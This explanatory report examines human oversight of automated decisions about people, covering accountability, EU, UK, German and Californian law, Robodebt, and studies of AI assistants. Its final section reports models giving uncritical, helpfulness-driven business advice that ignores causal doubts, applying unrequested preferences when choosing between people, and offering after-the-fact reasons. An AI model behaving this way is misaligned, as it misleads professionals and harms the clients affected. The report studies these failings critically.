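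One older argument for human review is weaker now that a language model can read a client's letter explaining why a course is unsuitable. But the model might not give the client's reason the right weight, and the service might not let that reason change the result.

### Someone to answer for the decision

*In defence of human intelligence (and fallibility) in social work* (Kerr, 2023) argues that a social worker who bases a decision on an AI-assisted risk assessment is responsible if something goes badly wrong. It warns that neither the regulator nor the courts will accept "AI told me to do it". Kerr holds that professionals must be accountable because they are fallible, and that the same fallibility underlies their capacity for empathy.

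Answering for a decision means giving reasons for it, correcting what went wrong and accepting the consequences. A tool may produce an explanation, but it cannot lose a professional licence or owe anyone an apology. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, treats answerability as important in a legal decision, independently of whether the result is correct.

It is much less clear that a professional can answer for a score she cannot assess. If the former cleaner's adviser signs a refusal because of the 30% on her screen, her only reason is that the tool produced a low number. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Kerr is also worried about this, and expects that social workers will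 bear responsibility for bad machine-led decisions while the makers of the tools escape it.

Professionals often answer for using things they can't verify themselves. A doctor who hasn't repeated a drug's clinical trials can still defend prescribing it, because others have tested it on similar patients, she knows its main risks, and she has checked that her patient isn't allergic to it. An adviser could defend using a tool's score in the same way if someone had tested the tool on similar clients and told her where it fails. Without such a test, the client could blame her for the decision but couldn't get an explanation of it from anyone.

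The former cleaner's adviser can fairly be held responsible for what she asked, whether the recorded facts are right and whether she ignored the reading difficulty. The service's managers should be responsible for choosing the tool, setting the cut-off and giving each adviser 665 clients. The supplier should be responsible for its claims about the tool's accuracy. Responsibility therefore requires identifiable people with enough knowledge and power to do something about a mistake. A manager could meet that requirement for a fully automated decision, so the argument does not show that a professional must decide each case.

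### Helping the client decide what she wants

The decisions discussed so far have had a fixed aim, such as giving grants to the right people. In career guidance, therapy and much of social work, the client is often still working out what she wants, and the conversation is part of the help. A therapist who gave a patient an accurate list of his problems after one minute would not have given him therapy. Kerr describes good decisions in social work as collaborative and relational. He also says that social workers reportedly spend about 80% of their time at a computer.

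A fictional 17-year-old is choosing between accountancy and youth work. The careers service's tool forecasts that she would earn more in accountancy and be more likely to complete the training. She scores each career from 0 to 10 for income and for how much she would value the work itself.

| | Income | The work itself |
|---|---|---|
| Accountancy | 8 | 4 |
| Youth work | 5 | 9 |

If w is the weight she gives to income, from 0 to 1, the overall value of each career is

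V = w × income + (1 − w) × work.

This comes to 4 + 4w for accountancy and 9 − 4w for youth work, so accountancy is better for her only if w exceeds 0.625. A better forecast could correct the income scores, but it can't determine how much income should matter to her. Huq accepts this kind of limit, though he rejects a general right to a human decision. Designers have to specify a machine-learning tool's goal in full, and he considers such tools unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component.

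If the pupil already knew how much each part of a career mattered to her, the tool could perhaps ask her and do the sum. But at 17, she may find out only by talking that she wants a high income mainly to reassure her parents, or that she likes the idea of youth work but would hate working every evening. The tool could instead predict which career would leave her more satisfied at 40, but someone would first have to decide that satisfaction at 40 is the aim. The career might also change what she values. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices change people so much that they can't rely on their present preferences to make them. After 20 years as an accountant, the pupil might be glad of her choice for reasons that wouldn't matter to her now.

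The forecast is still useful. If only one in ten trainees finds a job in youth work, she ought to know that before she chooses.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that the conversation must be with a human. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written replies did. The effect shrank when people learned that an AI had written the replies. A chatbot can also hold a long conversation with each client, which an adviser with hundreds of clients has no time to do. And human advisers can impose their own aims, for instance by steering a working-class pupil away from university.

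The argument is therefore strongest as a defence of the client's choice. Neither the tool nor the adviser should decide what the pupil wants from her working life, however accurate their predictions are. The argument doesn't apply when someone other than the client sets the aim of the decision. For example, a defendant does not choose the purpose of bail, and a jobseeker does not decide how a service should share out 150 places.

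### The price that clients pay

Less accurate human decisions harm clients, some more than others. Huq's main example is sentencing in American federal courts. Until 2005, judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges grew sharply and almost doubled in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. According to one study that Huq cites, a defendant could receive a sentence six months longer because he happened to get a harsh judge. A human made that decision, but it's hard to call it individual justice when the extra six months had nothing to do with the defendant's case.

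Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to using people's flaws as an argument for automation because they think this argument overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. A court's record of prejudice doesn't show that a tool takes everything important into account. But supporters of human decisions also have to compare the tool with the judges and advisers that clients actually get, who may be tired or prejudiced and may have only five minutes to decide.

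Human attention may also go to the people who need it least. Binns warns that individual justice could become unequal if only some clients receive human judgement. Levesque (2024) calls the exemption of elites from automated treatment "analog privilege". In one of her examples, online platforms moderate most people's posts in bulk and reserve human review for a select few. An employment service that offers a human decision only on request could create the same pattern, because a confident graduate is more likely to ask for one than a client who reads with difficulty.

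It also matters who would get the 50 extra wrong answers in the grant example. If they all went to people who had chosen an adviser despite knowing the risk, the service could defend them as a consequence of that choice. If they went mostly to applicants whom advisers tend to distrust, the service would be harming the people least likely to benefit from having an adviser decide.

### What clients prefer and what they are owed

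In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people often avoid medical care from a machine even when it performs as well as a doctor. In one study, they offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would do the assessment, compared with just over a quarter when a computer would. The researchers attribute much of this resistance to what they call uniqueness neglect, people's worry that a machine will overlook what is different about them. The resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the machine's care as personalised, or when the machine only supported a doctor's decision.

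Newer results are less reassuring about that last arrangement. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people identical medical advice under different labels. People rated it as less reliable and less empathetic when the label included AI, even alongside a doctor. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues gave people AI-written supportive messages, which they found more empathetic if they believed a person had written them. Most of this research measures reactions to labels and short texts, so it is weak evidence of what a client would choose after months with a good or bad adviser.

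The worry that a tool will miss what is unique about a person can also be mistaken. A tool that uses 400 characteristics may account for more of a person's circumstances than a doctor can in ten minutes. In the former cleaner's case the worry is justified, because the data don't include her difficulty with reading.

People's preference for a human can affect results even if it is mistaken, because a tool can't help people who don't use it. Suppose a machine were right in 90% of assessments and a doctor in 80%. With sign-up rates like those in the students' study, 100 offers of each would lead to about 32 correct assessments by the doctor and 24 by the machine. A service may therefore have a practical reason to provide a human, even if it has no duty to.

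Following public preferences can also lead to worse results. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, officials went back to choosing the sites themselves, and a much smaller share of the pipes they checked turned out to be defective.

Popularity plays some part in the creation of new rights. Shany (2023) lists broad political support, moral claims and an analysis of the problem among the things that have justified new human rights in practice. But a right that depended mainly on popularity could disappear when opinion changed. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may in time call for AI to make government decisions, and Huq thinks today's discomfort may puzzle the next generation.

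A client's preference doesn't by itself oblige a service to meet it. A public service can refuse a request for an adviser of the client's own race, for example. The service also keeps its duties to clients who don't mind whether it meets them, so someone who cheerfully accepts an automated refusal is still owed a way to correct a false record. If the former cleaner would rather discuss the course with a person, the service should arrange it where it can do so without taking help away from others. Whatever she prefers, it owes her the chance to say that she can't read the course material, and someone or something must then be able to change the booking.

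## What does the law require of the human who decides?

Suppose the former cleaner's employment service refuses her intensive support because of her score. The law may require a person to have taken part in that refusal, depending on where she lives and what kind of decision it is. Some laws give clients rights when nobody was really involved in a decision about them. Others regulate the person who oversees the tool, the screen that person uses and the organisation that employs them. A few forbid organisations from fully automating certain decisions.

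### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has legal effects. A low place on a counsellor's call list may not affect the client enough to count.

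There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. Even then, the person must be able to have a human look at the decision, give her own view and contest the result.

Organisations might try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the tool produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which facts had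 counted and how much, citing trade secrecy. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court was concerned that people would have no protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person has not objected.

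The judgment depends heavily on how the banks behaved. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website for legal scholars, noted that it was less clear whether a score could be a decision at all, and that the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders used the score. Unlike SCHUFA, an employment service often calculates the score and makes the decision itself. The client can then ask one organisation to explain both, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. Still, it would be odd if a service could avoid Article 22 by having counsellors sign refusals they never considered.

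It is difficult to prove that a professional draws strongly on a score, because even a counsellor who nearly always agrees with the tool might have reached the same conclusions without it. The bail trial in Dane County avoided this problem by hiding the recommendation from judges in some randomly chosen cases, and an employment service could do the same with its scores.

A client who is entitled to an explanation can demand more than a general description of the software. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another case about credit scoring, the Court held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually used to reach that person's result.

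The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider package, the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, objects that the proposal would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. However, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft compromise among member states appears to have dropped the changes to Article 22.

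### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Article 22 was much the same as the EU's until section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it on 5 February 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes the old rule as essentially a default ban on automated decisions. Mondaq's *UK data reform becomes reality* explains that organisations may now automate decisions if they provide safeguards, but that stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion.

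The safeguards apply to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, which the Act defines as decisions with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The organisation must tell the person about such a decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test has to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's health or performance at work. The government can decide by regulation whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular cases.

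The same section sets a different test for the intelligence services, which helps to show what the word "meaningful" adds. Under that test, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. Suppose a counsellor approves 200 proposed refusals with one click, without opening any of the files. She had the opportunity to reject them, so the decisions would not be entirely automated under this test, but it is hard to see how her involvement was meaningful.

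Each decision must also meet the test separately. In the earlier recruitment example, the manager read 150 files, but this added no human involvement to the software's earlier rejection of 450 applicants. This helps to explain the ICO's view that many employers are probably making solely automated decisions. The employer may still use the filter under the new Act, but it must offer those 450 applicants the safeguards.

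In both the UK and the EU, these rights are weak in practice because the client usually can't see how the organisation reached its decision. If the former cleaner receives a refusal with a counsellor's name at the bottom, she can't tell whether the counsellor spent half an hour on her case or two seconds.

### The EU's rules for overseers

A counsellor can also be fully involved in a decision and still rely on a bad score. Article 22 then does not protect the client, because the decision was not solely automated. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses this by regulating tools it classes as high-risk even where a person makes the final decision.

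Article 14 is mainly addressed to the companies that make these tools. They must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand what the tool can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the tool at all;
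- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The Act also requires the maker to help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The maker does not have to show that overseers resist this bias. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice from ChatGPT still affected the doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

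Article 26 covers the organisation (the "deployer" in the Act) that uses the tool. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor how the tool performs, and stop using it if it appears to present a serious risk. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk tool on them. Deployers must generally tell clients when such a tool is involved in decisions about them, and Article 86 gives many of those who suffer an adverse decision a right to an explanation of the tool's role in it.

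The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. Many of them are in professions that work with people.

| Area | Uses on the list include |
|---|---|
| Education | Deciding on admission, evaluating learning, assessing what level of education suits someone |
| Employment | Filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring performance |
| Public services | Deciding who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, and reducing or withdrawing them |
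| Credit and insurance | Scoring people's creditworthiness, setting the price of life and health insurance |
| Emergencies | Prioritising emergency calls, triaging patients |
| Justice | Helping a court to establish the facts or interpret and apply the law |

Some tools described earlier are hard to classify. The list doesn't name child protection, so a tool like the one at the Allegheny County hotline might not be covered unless it decides access to an essential service. A jobseeker's score is probably covered if it determines what help she can get, but the case is weaker if counsellors use it only to decide whom to phone first. The Act also exempts some listed tools that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never those that profile people. A maker of transcription software could argue that writing up a home visit is preparatory work, even though the record can influence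 later decisions.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a separate EU law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The rules for the uses in the table now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, an employment service in the EU has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but not with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which included medical devices when the Act was adopted, start on 2 August 2028.

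### Decisions that a machine may not make alone

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion means choosing what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of judgement is freedom to decide whether a vague condition, such as being "suitable" for a post, is met. A computer may therefore issue a bill for a fixed fee, if a law allows it, but may not choose between possible responses to a breach of the rules.

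A separate provision, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, covers social benefits and public employment services. It allows full automation where there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. The authority must also take into account any relevant facts the client has given that the automated procedure would not pick up. If the former cleaner lived in Germany and wrote on her form that she could not read the course material, the authority could not lawfully disregard this in an automated decision.

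Finland introduced a similar rule in May 2023. Its Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to automate matters that it has assessed in advance as not requiring case-by-case consideration. If part of a matter does require it, an official can assess that part and let the system complete the rest. People must write the rules for the automated decision in advance, which appears to prevent an authority from using a model that learned its rules from past data to make the decision.

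The limit does not depend on the tool's accuracy in either country. In Germany, even a tool that was right 99% of the time could not make a discretionary decision on its own.

But a legislature can get round such a limit by removing the official's discretion. If a law said that every jobseeker with a score below 35% must take a digital skills course, an official would have nothing to decide, and the former cleaner might be booked onto it automatically. Even an official who has discretion can sign whatever the tool proposes. German courts can overturn a decision if the official had discretion and failed to use it, but the client would first have to find out and go to court.

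The United States has no general rule of this kind, but some states have rules for particular sectors. Since January 2025, California has allowed only doctors and other qualified health professionals to decide that a health insurer should deny, delay or change treatment because it is not medically necessary. Insurers may use AI in the process, but the tool must not base its determination solely on data about a group of patients. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review a claim, using independent medical judgement, before an insurer denies it as medically unnecessary.

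These insurance laws restrict refusals but let insurers approve treatment automatically. This makes sense for patients, because a wrong refusal can seriously harm them, while approving treatment that their own doctor has recommended is much less likely to. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that California has now also passed a law for hospitals and clinics, AB 1979, which bars them from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

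### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The definition covers any computer system that assists or replaces human judgement with a score, classification or recommendation derived from data analysis. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that this could include attendance analytics and customer ratings.

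An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. That person might look at the employee's work, read the personnel file or interview witnesses. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or can't corroborate it, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human confirmed the output, and give her a contact. She can then ask for a description of her own data that the system used.

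The former cleaner was dismissed from her last job. Suppose that job had been in California, under this law, and her employer had dismissed her because software gave her a low score for punctuality. A manager would have had to check the score first, but the law would have let him use the same data that produced it. If the score came from a faulty electronic time clock, he could open the clock's records, find 12 late arrivals and confirm the score in good faith. He would need other evidence to discover the fault, such as what her supervisor remembered. The law allows him to look for such evidence but doesn't require it.

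The National Law Review also notes that the law does not define "primarily relies" and expects disputes over the term. An employer could claim that the score was only one of several factors. The law makes this defence harder by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once it is shown that the employer used an automated system in the decision. The employer must then prove that it did not rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules on review and notice.

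Enforcement may be a greater weakness. The penalty is $500 per violation. The law gives employees no separate right to sue, although they may try to use another California statute that lets workers bring claims for Labor Code breaches. Public prosecutors can also sue and seek punitive damages.

SB 947 covers dismissal and discipline but not hiring, so it does not help the 450 applicants whom the software rejected, although other rules on discrimination and privacy may. The version Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

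### Can people do what these laws ask?

All these laws assume that a person who takes part in a decision can improve it. The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made without a human, some required that officials be free to depart from the tool's advice, and some required meaningful human involvement.

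Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, and when they overrule a tool they often make the decision worse. He concludes that a rule meant to restrain bad tools can make them easier to introduce. If critics object to an agency buying a tool that makes serious mistakes, the agency can answer them by promising that an official will review every result. The purchase then goes ahead, but if the official can't find the mistakes, the review leaves the people affected no better off.

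Before an agency adopts a tool, he would require it to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The agency's case would then be open to public review and need democratic approval.

Green's first point goes too far if it is meant to cover all oversight, since the workers at the Allegheny County hotline did resist many wrong scores. But his conclusion still follows, because an agency usually doesn't know whether its staff catch the tool's mistakes, and most of the laws above don't require it to find out. An employment service could appoint trained counsellors with full authority to override the tool, as Article 26 requires, and never learn how many of the tool's errors they miss.

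The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the nearest thing to a reply to Green from regulators. The paper offers no legal interpretation, and it concedes much of Green's case. It lists a dozen common assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed, including that automation does not influence human judgement, that staff have the authority to disagree, and that a human and a machine work better together.

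One of its examples comes from Polish employment offices, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, so they formally had the power that Article 14 is meant to secure. But they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the result, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

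The EDPS nevertheless thinks oversight can work, and adopts four conditions for it from research by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a technical means of intervening, access to relevant information, the freedom to override the tool, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they want to prevent harm to the people affected. The paper describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

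Articles 14 and 26 correspond fairly well to the first three conditions. They can hardly guarantee good intentions, and they do not expressly require giving overseers enough time, though one could read this into the duty to support them. The EDPS tells organisations to provide enough time for review.

The EDPS says organisations should presume that a tool is deciding by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and should apply the safeguards that such a tool would need. This resembles the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment, although the EDPS stresses that it is not classifying all such tools as automated decision-making. It also says oversight should "complement, not compensate for" a system's weaknesses, so an organisation should not use a defective tool and hope that staff will catch the errors.

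Green and the EDPS therefore disagree more about what an organisation must do before it starts using the tool than about the facts. The EDPS describes the conditions under which oversight can be effective and urges organisations to create them. Green would not let a public agency use the tool until it had shown that its oversight works. His demand is stricter, but it would also prevent an agency from merely stating in its application that a human reviews every decision.

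### The nearest person to blame

Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone raises a different problem with these laws. Elish, quoted by the EDPS, says such a zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The employer and the makers of the system decided what the operator could see and how long she had to react, but they are further from the event and harder to blame.

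The EDPS describes a crash in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. Investigators also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case shows how a person whose job is to watch a machine can end up with most of the legal responsibility for a failure that several parties helped cause, though it is not a pure case of a crumple zone because the driver was partly to blame.

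Laws that require a human overseer could make this more common, because they ensure that there is always somebody to blame. But Article 26 puts its obligations on the deployer, and California's law fines the employer, so neither penalises the individual reviewer for a badly organised check. A social worker or doctor also answers to a professional regulator, however, and these laws don't stop that regulator from disciplining her for a mistake that her employer gave her no time to find.

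### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of the human work from deciding who owed money to the benefits agency, Centrelink. It ran from 2016 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The system compared the income people had reported to Centrelink with their tax office records. Staff had previously investigated mismatches before deciding that someone owed money, but Robodebt largely left it to recipients to prove that they didn't.

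Many of the debts came from an averaging error. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only an annual figure, which the system spread evenly across the year. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other 13. He truthfully reported no income while he was claiming. His annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so the system would record A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight he was on benefits.

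Anyone who looked at his payslips would have seen the mistake. According to the EDPS, staff were still formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy. The scheme had also removed the investigation that made the review useful.

In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on this averaging was not lawful, and the next year it announced refunds of A$721 million. In 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". More careful reviewers could have spared many people a false debt by correcting individual cases, but the government would still have had no legal right to use the method.

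## How should a general AI assistant answer a professional's question about a client?

The Australian government designed Robodebt for a single purpose, but many professionals also use general AI assistants, which were not designed for the specific decision they are making. Suppose the former cleaner's adviser can offer her either the digital skills course or a work placement in a hospital kitchen. The adviser copies the client's file into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude and asks which one to recommend.

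The assistant's answer will probably be more useful to read than the 30% score on her employer's screen, because it can compare the two options, suggest a third and give reasons. But the employment service can check its scores against what happened to past clients, while the assistant has no known error rate for questions like this one, and its reasons may sound just as good when its recommendation is wrong.

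The assistant also has only the facts that the adviser pasted. The file doesn't mention the client's difficulty with reading, which came up in conversation. A scoring tool lacks that fact too, but it uses the same list of facts for everyone, so an adviser can learn what it leaves out. The facts an assistant has depend on what the adviser types each time, and its answer may also depend on how she words the question.

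### Asking the same question again

For many professional questions, nobody finds out which recommendation was right, so nobody can count an assistant's mistakes. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, suggest checking how well a recommendation holds up when the question changes. They label each recommendation by the first test it fails.

| What changes | Example for the former cleaner | Label if the recommendation changes |
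|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the model answers the same question ten more times | The adviser's original question | No Warrant |
| The wording or the order of the options | "Which would be the worse choice?" | No Warrant |
| The case becomes more specific | The same client, who also reads with difficulty | Conditional Warrant |
| The case becomes broader or shifts to a related one | Any jobseeker over 50 | Basic Warrant |

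A recommendation that never changes gets the label Strong Warrant. If the recommendation changes in the third row, the original may still be right, but the adviser needs to find out whether the extra detail applies to her client.

Vardi and Sedoc wrote 100 questions, each with two possible answers, on 22 everyday and professional topics and gave them to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The share of recommendations with No Warrant ranged from 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model. Even GPT-5.6 Sol reached Strong Warrant on only 36 questions.

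The first test is strict, because a model that chooses the course nine times out of ten has only a 35% chance of choosing it in all ten repeats (0.9¹⁰). No Warrant can therefore describe a model that leans clearly one way. Some changes of answer are also reasonable when the options are about equally good. An adviser who asks twice and gets the same answer has learned little, because a model choosing at random between two options would repeat its answer half the time.

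Asking the assistant how confident it is doesn't reliably show whether its answer is warranted. One question was whether a musician is better off selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100% confidence but changed their answer when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence when choosing whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its choice passed every test. Across all the questions, more confident answers tended to be better warranted, but the correlation was far from perfect.

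To test the labels, Vardi and Sedoc put each question to about 20 people. People agreed with one another more on questions where the model's recommendation had a stronger label, and this pattern was statistically significant for six of the seven models. On a separate set of 40 questions, which included hiring decisions, the models' labels matched experts' expected labels in 30% to 60% of cases.

However, people can agree and still be wrong, and a model can be wrong even if it never changes its answer. For example, if an assistant always steered women over 50 away from training, its recommendation could pass every test. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge this problem. They did not test real client cases, so their percentages don't show how often an assistant's advice to a careers service would change.

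The former cleaner's adviser could still use the method. She could start a new conversation, reverse the order of the options, and then add one detail at a time. If the recommendation switches to the placement when she mentions the reading difficulty, she knows that reading matters to the choice. But someone has to think of reading first, and an automatic list of variations might not include it. Vardi and Sedoc suggest letting the decision-makers add their own variations.

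### Advice and causes

Suppose the file also shows that 60% of the people who finished the digital skills course last year found work, compared with 40% of other clients. The course may have helped them, or it may have attracted people who would have found work anyway. A careful assistant would mention both possibilities before recommending the course based on those figures.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether language models do this. Each of its six business scenarios described an improvement that coincided with the use of AI, without enough evidence that AI had caused it. In one, firms that adopted AI had cut their labour costs by an average of 15%, but they may have differed from other firms in size or industry.

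Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered two versions of each scenario ten times, for a total of 480 answers. One version asked for an academic examination of causal relationships in the data. The other asked for management advice to present at a meeting. Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause or the lack of a comparison group. A general remark about considering the matter carefully did not count.

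Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the academic answers were cautious, but only 7% to 18% of the advice was. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to introduce AI. In the other five scenarios, users asked for things like help with a proposal or a way to explain a plan, and only one of the 200 answers to them was cautious.

The models could identify the problem when someone raised it. In a second experiment, Okumura asked them once, after they had given their advice, to reconsider it from the perspective of causal relationships. Between 73% and 100% of their new answers were cautious.

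The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for advice, because the academic version also told the models to think about causes. But a busy adviser is unlikely to mention causes either, so the low figures may be closer to what she would get. Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the answers, including its own. Okumura checked 50 pieces of its advice by hand and gave the same grade to 90% of them. All the prompts were in Japanese and concerned AI in business, so the rates may differ for careers advice.

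The adviser can apply the finding with little effort. She can ask "How should I judge whether this course would help her?", which leaves the decision open, rather than "Help me make the case for this course", which invites the assistant to argue for a decision she has already made. She can then ask what else might explain the 60%. Only one of Okumura's scenarios used an open question like this, so the benefit of the wording is less certain than the benefit of the follow-up.

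### Choosing between two people

A recommendation can also reflect an unstated view of who should get help. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had five language models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. The two requests differed only in the person's country. One country was always in the Global North, a group of mostly rich countries, and the other in the Global South, which is poorer on average but includes rich countries such as Qatar.

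The models made 304,429 choices. The table shows how often they chose the person from the Global South. The first two columns give the median across different resources and academic ranks, and the last gives the mean.

| Model | Global South person listed second | Global South person listed first | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 92.0% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 92.3% | 80.5% |
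| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 81.0% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 51.9% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2.3% | 20.4% | 14.9% |

The three large models seemed to respond mainly to poverty. When the two countries had equal incomes, AlDahoul and colleagues estimated that Claude would choose the person from the Global South 48% of the time, Gemini 60% and GPT-4o 35%. The two small models favoured the Global North whatever the countries' incomes. The researchers could not tell whether size, training data or developers' safety work explained the difference.

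AlDahoul and colleagues point out that favouring the person from a poorer country is a defensible way to break a tie. But the professor had not asked for that rule, and a different model would have applied nearly the opposite one. The same could happen if the former cleaner and another client both wanted the one place in the hospital kitchen. One assistant might favour the client with the worst prospects and another the client most likely to succeed, but the service should choose between those aims itself.

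The models' written reasons might not alert the adviser. The reasons included limited resources and barriers to access for people from the Global South, and strong academic traditions and research networks for people from the Global North. Either explanation sounds sensible to someone who sees only one answer. The models also generated their explanations after making the choice, so the explanations may not reflect what produced it.

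An adviser who asks about one client at a time may never see a model's preference between nationalities. When the researchers first gave the models a single request, every model approved it, whatever the person's country. When asked to choose between two people, Claude declined to pick either in 3.3% of its responses, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality alone is discrimination.

The experiment was artificial, since real applicants differ in more than their country, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are now old. But small models like Llama and Gemma can run on a laptop, so a service that wants to keep client files off outside servers might choose one. It should first test how the model treats different groups.

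### Rules for customers and guidance for models

From 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include employment, education, housing, medicine and essential government services. The rule covers decisions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services.

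OpenAI also forbids customers from evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits. Asking the assistant to compare two courses for someone with a given work history is probably acceptable, but asking it to rate how motivated the former cleaner seems from her case notes comes much closer to what OpenAI forbids.

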